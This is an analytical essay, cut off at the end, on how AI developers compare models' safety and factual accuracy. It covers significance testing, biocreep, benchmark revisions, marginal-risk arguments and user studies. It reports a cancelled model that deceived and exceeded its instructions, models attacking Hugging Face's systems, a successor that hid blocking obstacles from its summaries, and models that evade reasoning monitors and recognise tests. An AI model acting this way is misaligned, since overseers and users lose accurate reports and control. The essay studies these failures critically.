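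Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). She said it missed OpenAI's bar for staying within the scope of a task, acting only with authorisation, and reporting its actions openly (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a similar New York Times report.

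GPT-6 Astra set a high standard for its successor on these points. In its launch post, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Like the user-flagged conversations, the test was based on a failure of earlier models, in this case a July incident in which OpenAI's own models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI specified that Sol's figure was "without production safeguards" but did not make clear in that sentence whether Astra's was too. A successor can match Astra's score on this test but cannot improve on it, although a score of zero on one test does not mean that the behaviour has disappeared.

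Seven weeks after the cancellation, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These models also had regressions. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this behaviour "Blocker Deception" and devotes a section of the system card to it.

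Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the card's other main findings. Both models had become easier to jailbreak, or talk into giving help they should refuse, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A rule against any regression in honesty would therefore have stopped both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's statements suggest two differences between them.

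One difference is that GPT-6.1 was more likely both to overstep its authority and to misreport what it had done, which Jackson calls "a potentially dangerous combination". The two problems are worse together than separately because the user relies on the report to find out that the model has overstepped. GPT-6.2 became worse at reporting obstacles but, on most tests, no worse at staying within bounds. If it cannot open the file with March's sales and does not say so in its summary, the annual total will be too low and the user may act on it, which is a real harm even though the model has not accessed anything it shouldn't have.

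The other difference is that OpenAI had a partial remedy for GPT-6.2. It added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, and reported that they substantially reduce the omissions. A company that builds its own agent on the model would presumably have to write similar instructions.

This plausibly explains why one model was acceptable and the other was not, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI refers to a bar but does not say how high it is. Developers publish system cards with releases, so a cancelled model normally has no published scores to compare with the released model's. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than GPT-6.2 or only slightly worse. Outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 because a second cancellation in two months would have hurt the company too much.

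OpenAI at least compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the right model, GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have been easier to beat. Mowshowitz objects that even this comparison is too generous. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The objection has some force. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and GPT-6.2 suspects tests more often than its predecessor did, then it could behave worse in ordinary use despite equal scores. Equal scores do not prove this, since recognising a test need not change what a model does.

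### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

OpenAI describes a new model as performing "comparably" to the old one when it finds no statistically significant difference between them. By convention, a difference is significant if two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The test helps avoid false alarms, but it cannot show that two models are equally good, because almost any difference will be insignificant if the sample is small enough.

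Sol's result on extremism is a case in point. The share of its answers that met the policy fell to 90.6%, from 94.3% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI classed the two as comparable. It did not give the number of prompts next to the score, so assume for the moment that there were 200. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of prompts given to each model, the standard error of the difference is

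√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which comes to about 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors either side of the measured decline of 3.7 points. It therefore runs from an improvement of 1.5 points to a decline of 8.9. Zero lies inside the interval, so the decline is not significant. But a decline of eight points, which would more than double the rate of bad answers, lies inside it too. The accurate summary is that the test was too small to tell.

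The actual test may have been even smaller, with only 53 prompts. OpenAI's table gives extremism scores for six models, and all six match, after rounding, 3, 4 or 5 failures in 53 prompts. The only other totals below 200 that fit are 106 and 159. With 53 prompts, the comparison between Sol and its predecessor would be five failures against three. This is an inference from rounded figures, and it would not hold if OpenAI averaged several attempts at each prompt.

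Small tests also make improvements hard to detect. On conversations about eating disorders with users under 18, the score rose from 63.5% for the June update to 80.8% for Sol. But OpenAI called the under-18 results broadly comparable and reported no statistically significant differences. By the same formula, a rise that large would be significant with as few as 50 prompts.

Medical researchers normally show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one by fixing a non-inferiority margin before the trial, which is the largest decline they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the treatments lies on the acceptable side of that margin. Under this test, a developer would have to show that its new model is not unacceptably worse, rather than being cleared when there is too little evidence of a decline. With a small sample, a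 significance test can easily miss a real decline, whereas a model will usually fail a non-inferiority test. With the 200 assumed prompts, Sol would pass on extremism only if OpenAI had been willing to accept a decline of nine points.

The smaller the margin by which a new model may be worse than the previous one, the more prompts a developer needs to test it. If both models meet the policy 94.3% of the time, the developer needs about 8,400 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is less than one point worse. For a margin of five points, about 340 are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually reduces it, because prompts that are easy or hard for both models then add less noise to the comparison. Even so, OpenAI could hardly apply a one-point margin to every category with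 a few dozen difficult conversations in each.

Significance tests help distinguish real regressions from chance. The August card compares Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant in 21 categories of disallowed content, teenage safety, images and simulated conversations. If nothing had changed and the categories were independent, there would be about a 41% chance of a significant worsening in at least one category. A developer that cancelled every model with one significant regression would therefore cancel many that were no worse. But Sol had significant regressions in three categories (gore, sexual content and simulated conversations about self-harm), which would rarely happen by chance. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an additional filter outside the model.

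### How small declines add up

If the comparator changes with every release, quality can fall steadily even when each model passes a well-run non-inferiority test, a problem that statisticians who design drug trials call biocreep. For example, if a model gives acceptable answers 95% of the time and the margin is one point, its successor can pass with just over 94%. The next model is compared with that successor, not the original, so it can pass with just over 93%. After five releases, the score can be close to 90%, and the rate of bad answers will have nearly doubled without the developer breaking its rule.

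Medical device regulation provides a real example. Under section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many devices without a clinical trial if the regulator finds them "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That earlier device may have reached the market the same way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The chain went back through dozens of devices over more than five decades to early metal hips that surgeons had since abandoned. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

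In both cases, the company compares each new product with the one just before it, so no one has to ask how far the latest product has moved from the last one that somebody examined thoroughly. The cases differ in that a company can replace a chatbot overnight, but not a hip, and that OpenAI tests each new model, while the hip's manufacturer could rely largely on similarity of design.

A simple remedy is to keep an old model in the comparison permanently. OpenAI does this to some extent. Its August table goes back four versions, to GPT-5.3 Instant, and shows no steady drift. Scores for gore fell from 81.2% to 60.4% with the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant, recovered to 82.7% by June and fell again to 76.5% with Sol. Most of the self-harm scores improved over the period. Sol scored lowest of the six models on extremism, but the test is so small that this could easily be chance.

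Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the tests change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. It also replaced its older safety tests when models began to get nearly everything right on them. Both practices are sensible, since a test that every model passes can't show differences between models. But they mean that only OpenAI can check for drift over several years. It would have to keep old models available, run them on new tests and publish the results.

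### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

Comparisons between two models also depend on the developer reporting both figures consistently. OpenAI changed figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch post on September 3, 2026, including the hallucination rates of both Astra and its predecessor. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from archived copies of the page in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

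| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |

The middle version was online when most people could first open the page. In it, Astra's error rate appeared half as high as before. The relative reduction from Sol's error rate to Astra's grew from 66% to 79%, but the absolute difference between the two rates shrank slightly. A developer that wanted to claim the greatest possible progress would have quoted the relative reduction from the middle version.

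OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised either. He said the model's version, settings and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

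The reply is reasonable in general, but it does not fully explain these figures. Both models' rates fell by between two and three points and then returned exactly to their original values. Random, independent noise would be as likely to move the rates in opposite directions as in the same one. It looks more like OpenAI changed something the two tests shared, such as the settings, the grader or the choice of prompts, and then reversed the change. The change may have been an honest correction that turned out to be mistaken. Chen would like companies to state what they changed in an assessment whenever they revise a number, which OpenAI could have done here in one sentence.

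Other revisions changed only Sol's scores. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Sol's score went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Astra still led Sol after every revision, including those that did not favour it.

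The episode matters more for small differences than for large ones. An advantage of seven or eight points exceeds a few points of noise. But if repeating a test can move a hallucination rate by two points, OpenAI could not show with a single run that a model is less than one point worse than its predecessor. Users cannot judge the noise for themselves because, as two Stanford researchers told Forlini, the system card does not give the number of test items.

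### Anthropic, Google and the missing absolute limit

OpenAI's two main competitors report their results in much the same way. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't tell how often either model failed. Where a result had worsened slightly, Google labelled it "non-egregious", based on a manual review of the failures.

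Google did publish absolute scores for factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows clear progress in knowledge but not necessarily fewer false statements, because the score does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

Since late 2025, Anthropic's system cards have reported the shares of factual questions that each new Claude model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer, alongside results for earlier models. Together, the three shares show whether a model has gained accuracy by knowing more or by guessing more, which OpenAI's two PersonQA figures showed only indirectly.

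None of the three companies, nor any other major developer, appears to publish an absolute limit on factual errors. Their safety frameworks instead set thresholds for severe dangers. Poor alignment results can also lead to a model's cancellation, as happened with GPT-6.1, and OpenAI ran tests that could have blocked even internal use of Astra. But OpenAI has not published the scores that would lead to either outcome, and these tests measure the model's conduct, not the accuracy of its answers.

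The closest thing to a fixed standard for ordinary answers covers child safety rather than factual accuracy. Google states in its model cards that Gemini models met "required launch thresholds" for child safety that expert teams had developed, but it does not give the values. The example shows that a developer can hold a general-purpose chatbot to a standard that does not depend on how the previous model performed, at least where it considers the harm serious enough.

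## Comparison with other companies' models

A developer can also defend releasing a flawed model by arguing that competitors' models make about as many mistakes. If people would otherwise use those models, the release adds little harm, because someone who gets a false answer from the new model would probably have got one elsewhere. This argument doesn't require the new model to be better than its predecessor, or even good.

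### Marginal risk

In its general form, the argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) to assess deliberate misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. One example is a model that gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The same information is on the internet, so the model's answers alone do not show that releasing the model made an attack more likely.

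Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates how much risk exists without the model, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that six were incomplete.

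The method does not always favour release. In 2024 it showed a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. It showed a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models could be tuned to depict a particular person and amateurs found them much easier to use than photo-editing software.

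Factual errors don't involve an attacker, but most of the steps still apply. Suppose a new chatbot sometimes misstates the maximum dose of a painkiller. The existing risk is that people get the wrong dose from other chatbots or websites, and the existing defences include the package leaflet and the pharmacist. The new chatbot adds to the risk if it gets the dose wrong more often than the alternatives, or if it attracts people who would otherwise have read the leaflet.

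A simple formula separates those two effects. Let e be the new model's error rate, r the rate of the rivals it replaces, and g the share of its answers that go to questions nobody would otherwise have asked a chatbot. For each answer the new model gives, the number of false chatbot answers in the world changes by

e − (1 − g) × r

If a new model and its rivals all have an error rate of 5%, and a fifth of the new model's use doesn't replace use of a rival, every million answers it gives add 10,000 false ones. With an error rate of 4.5%, it would still add 5,000, and it would need a rate of 4% or less to add none. An equally accurate model adds no false answers only if all its users come from rivals, which is unlikely for a product that its maker advertises to new customers. The harm from the extra false answers depends on what the new users would have done without a chatbot.

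Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because others can retrain an open model and weaken its protections. Retraining could also weaken a model's tendency to acknowledge when it does not know something.

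### How often rival models guess

To use this argument for factual errors, a developer needs evidence that its rivals' models are as error-prone. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most direct comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and each has one short answer. The models cannot search the web and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grades the answers.

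Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. The table combines results on the new set from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column is the conditional hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The two columns before it are calculated from the published scores, as are the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the conditional rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

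| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 12–21% | 9–14% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy but did not state the figure in its launch article. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is therefore a range between the figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

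The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess more than half the time when they lack the answer, unlike Google's. Gemini 4 Argon gives about one wrong answer for every six from Fable 5.2, but it gives 31 fewer right answers per 100 questions. As on SimpleQA, the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each, which puts Fable 5.2 first with 67, followed by Carbon with 54, Opus 5.5 with 48 and Argon with 46. If each wrong answer lost five points, Argon would lead with about 38, ahead of Carbon with 35, Fable 5.2 with 19 and Opus 5.5 with −21. This second ranking is only a rough guide, because the models might abstain more if told about the larger penalty.

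The conditional rate can mislead on its own. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page. The rate also depends on settings. Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium.

The choice of questions can change the gap between two companies' models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a conditional rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the old question set, and 4% and 50% on the new one. The revision removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Those corrections may explain why Argon's rate fell more, since faulty questions can account for a large part of the errors counted against a model that makes few mistakes.

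Independent tests can also check a developer's own claims. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the conditional rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points to 63%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell by half, from about 38% to 19%. OpenAI's launch post gave much lower rates for Astra. Some versions of the post gave 4.2%, about two-thirds below Sol's rate, and the version online when most people could first open it gave 2%, about four-fifths below. OpenAI's rates cannot be compared directly with those of Artificial Analysis, because the two tests use different questions and calculate the rate differently, but both tests show a large improvement.

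Rankings like these may also influence what developers build. Kalai and colleagues had complained that the main benchmarks reward guessing. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the second component is 100% minus the conditional rate, the index discourages guessing even though accuracy has more weight. Opus 5.5 doesn't answer correctly on only about 35 questions in 100, so each extra error raises its conditional rate considerably. An additional guess therefore raises its index score only when the guess is at least 84% likely to be right. For Carbon the threshold is about 58%.

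### Fewer errors and more refusals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI's tests included two sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer without browsing. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and hallucinated more. OpenAI credited the Claude models with recognising their own uncertainty, but argued that so many refusals limited their usefulness and noted that their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

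Based on this result, Anthropic could defend Claude by saying it made fewer false statements, and OpenAI could defend o3 by saying it helped more people.

These differences between companies do not last. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on both accuracy and net score, despite a conditional rate of 88%. Within a year Google had released Argon, with a rate of 4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 was guessing as often as GPT-6 Astra. A developer that justifies its error rate by comparison with its rivals may therefore have to withdraw that justification within months. Google's change also suggests that high rates of guessing are not simply a limit of the technology, although Argon's accuracy on the old questions was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

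Google runs its own comparison, the FACTS Leaderboard, which tests whether a model keeps to a document it is given, recalls facts from memory, finds them by searching, and describes images correctly. These December 2025 scores are from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), with averages added for the second and third models.

| Model | Document | Memory | Search | Images | Average |
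|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

A Google model came first on FACTS, a test that Google designed, although the company keeps some questions private and accepts models from other developers. The gap is largest on memory questions, probably in large part because FACTS gives no credit for abstaining. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of these questions, while GPT-5 declined 13% and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly.

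A month earlier, Jackson and colleagues had ranked an older Claude model, Claude 4.1 Opus, first of 36 on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly (39% compared with 36%) but guessed on 81% of the rest. AA-Omniscience rewarded Claude's caution, while FACTS did not. Both tests could also favour particular companies, because FACTS uses Wikipedia as its standard of truth for the memory questions and Artificial Analysis selected questions partly by trying them on existing models. Rankings also vary by subject, with models from three different companies leading in the six fields that AA-Omniscience covers.

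### Answers about news and public services

Much of what people ask AI models goes beyond short factual questions. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

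The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. DIGIT lists some of the errors that the earlier study found, including ChatGPT's claims that Rishi Sunak was still the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon was still Scotland's first minister.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited chatbots at about the same time, in August 2025. It asked each chatbot about ten false claims then in circulation, presenting each claim in three ways, from an innocent question to a request for help spreading it. Its ranking of the four assistants in the EBU study was the exact reverse of that study's ranking.

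| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem (EBU and BBC) | Answers repeating a false claim (NewsGuard) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 14 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 12 of 30 |
| Copilot | 37% | 11 of 30 |
| Gemini | 76% | 5 of 30 |

The two studies measured different faults. Gemini did badly in the first largely because its sourcing was poor, and an answer can be true without a proper source. NewsGuard tested how well the chatbots resisted a falsehood contained in the question. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so the differences between Perplexity, ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over Perplexity probably is not. Google could have cited NewsGuard's figures and Perplexity the first study's, and both companies would have quoted them correctly.

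Forum AI's later *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of responses, with large differences between models. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. Comparing the 30% with the EBU's 20% doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the EBU counted only major inaccuracies, while Forum AI included wrong dates and figures.

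A ranking of models in English may not hold in other languages. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services. The chatbots did worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources. English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sources for every region, although only one of the six services publishes in English.

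Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a benchmark in 2026 that repeats the same questions over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere.

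Repeating the questions daily reveals a weakness in most of the other comparisons. If a chatbot answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, its rank in a one-day test depends partly on the day. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank models precisely, but asking a longer list once would not reveal this inconsistency. In a separate analysis that August, Full Fact (2026) also found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims that the charity had already written about.

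The Open Data Institute found that small models often answered questions about British government services roughly as well as large, closed ones such as GPT-4.1, at lower cost. A public body could therefore choose a cheap model, so a developer that wants to show its own model adds little harm would have to compare it with cheap models as well as the most popular rival.

### Rules that refer to other models

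Comparisons with other models also appear in formal rules. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter sets lighter duties for developers whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, they need not bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question.

Under the Code, the reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur, and must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The Code presumes that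 a developer knows enough about its own models. A developer could also use a rival's model as the reference, but would seldom know enough about a closed one.

This form of comparison is demanding because a rival's popularity doesn't prove that its model is safe. It is less demanding for models released before the chapter, which can qualify without completing the Code's own assessment but must still meet the other conditions.

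The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Factual error is not among them, but the Code lists a tendency to hallucinate as a model trait that could contribute to a systemic risk, meaning one that threatens society on a large scale. A signatory might therefore have to consider hallucination if it could cause widespread harm to public health, for instance, but the Code sets no limit on ordinary false answers.

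Companies' own frameworks go further in letting them respond to a competitor:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
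- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. A revision in February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.
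- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, since some measures do much less good if only one company takes them.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison into its thresholds. It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere may not count.

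All four clauses concern severe dangers. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clauses therefore don't cover whether a developer may release a model that makes as many factual errors as its competitors. For such errors, companies can compare themselves with any competitor they choose, and they don't have to confirm the competitor's results or announce that they have lowered a standard.

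### When every developer cites the others

Suppose five companies' models each answer 100 million questions a day, and 5% of the answers are false. Together they give 25 million false answers a day. If one company withdraws its model and its users switch to the other four, the total stays the same. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own release doesn't change the total, even though the five releases together account for all the false answers.

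In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act that makes no difference alone can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On his view, the companies' calculation is correct but does not settle whether any of them acts acceptably.

The argument leaves out the benefit of one company improving its own model. In the example, if one company cuts its error rate to 2% and keeps its users, there are 3 million fewer false answers a day, whatever the other four do. Even if half its users leave because the model now says "I don't know" too often, there are 1.5 million fewer. A company may be justified in not withdrawing its model when its rivals' models are equally bad, but that doesn't justify passing up an improvement it could make.

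Comparing rivals with each other can also hide a decline across the industry. The chatbots NewsGuard tested declined to answer 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. A company whose results worsened at the average pace would have kept its place in the ranking, and would have had to look at earlier years' results to notice the decline.

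The choice of rival also matters. Someone defending Fable 5.2's conditional rate of 57% can compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% instead of Carbon's 11%. Leaving out Carbon may be reasonable, since Google had offered it only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it, and a model that people cannot get is not a real alternative. But the comparison would be more convincing if developers named the rivals and tests before the results came in, and included the best model the public can use.

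Equal error rates also don't show whether two models make the same errors. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, so a user who consults both will usually see them disagree when one is wrong. The second model provides no check if both always make the same errors. Kapoor and colleagues raise a related concern that many products depending on one model could all fail in the same way. A release whose errors differ from those of rival models may do less harm than one with the same errors, but none of the rankings above measures how much models' errors overlap.

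Defenders of the comparison can answer some of these objections well. A company that holds back alone may lose users to a less careful competitor, leaving it with less money and influence to improve the field. Rivalry can also raise standards. OpenAI's conditional rate fell by 41 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's fell even further in a year, while outsiders were publishing these figures. Companies have a reason to advertise low error rates if customers can check them, though the declines don't prove that competition caused the improvement.

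OpenAI's clause on severe risks partly addresses the fear of a race to the bottom. If every company had to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites, the least careful company could never justify weakening its own. However, the others could still weaken theirs almost to its level, and a company that ignored the rule could lead them all to weaken theirs further.

A relative rule of this kind therefore needs something outside the group of companies to stop the decline. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer's safety team or management should not decide alone what risk is morally acceptable, but should find out what society accepts. Engineers in older industries can often look up a threshold in an approved technical standard, but Gipiškis and colleagues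 acknowledge that developers of the most advanced AI cannot yet do this. Until they can, a developer can use its rivals' results to show that a release makes matters little worse, but it has to defend the existing level of error on other grounds.

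## Comparison with people and with doing without AI

A chatbot can rank above all its rivals on benchmarks and still leave someone worse off than if they had used a search engine, asked a pharmacist or had no advice. These rankings compare the models' answers, but the harm depends on what people do with those answers. A user may leave out an important symptom, overlook the right suggestion among several, or believe a wrong one. A flawed model can still do good if its users would have made more mistakes without it and they catch enough of its errors.

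Researchers can test this by giving some people a model, leaving others to manage as they usually would, and comparing the two groups. Two large health studies did this and got very different results, although both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Members of the public judging symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

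The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario themselves, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

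The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points were lost before users had to decide on a final answer. At least another 34 points were lost when users left the relevant condition out of that answer.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The second loss arose because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described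 a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

On their project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off relying on online searches or their own judgement than on AI. The evidence supports this for naming conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more to a sick person, and every group chose wrongly more often than rightly.

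Developers would not have found this problem with the usual automated tests. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

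The study is limited because its symptoms were imaginary and its data dates from autumn 2024, so the models are several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main reason people failed to name the right condition. A newer model would help more if its questions were better and its advice clearer.

### Clinicians with a model checking their work

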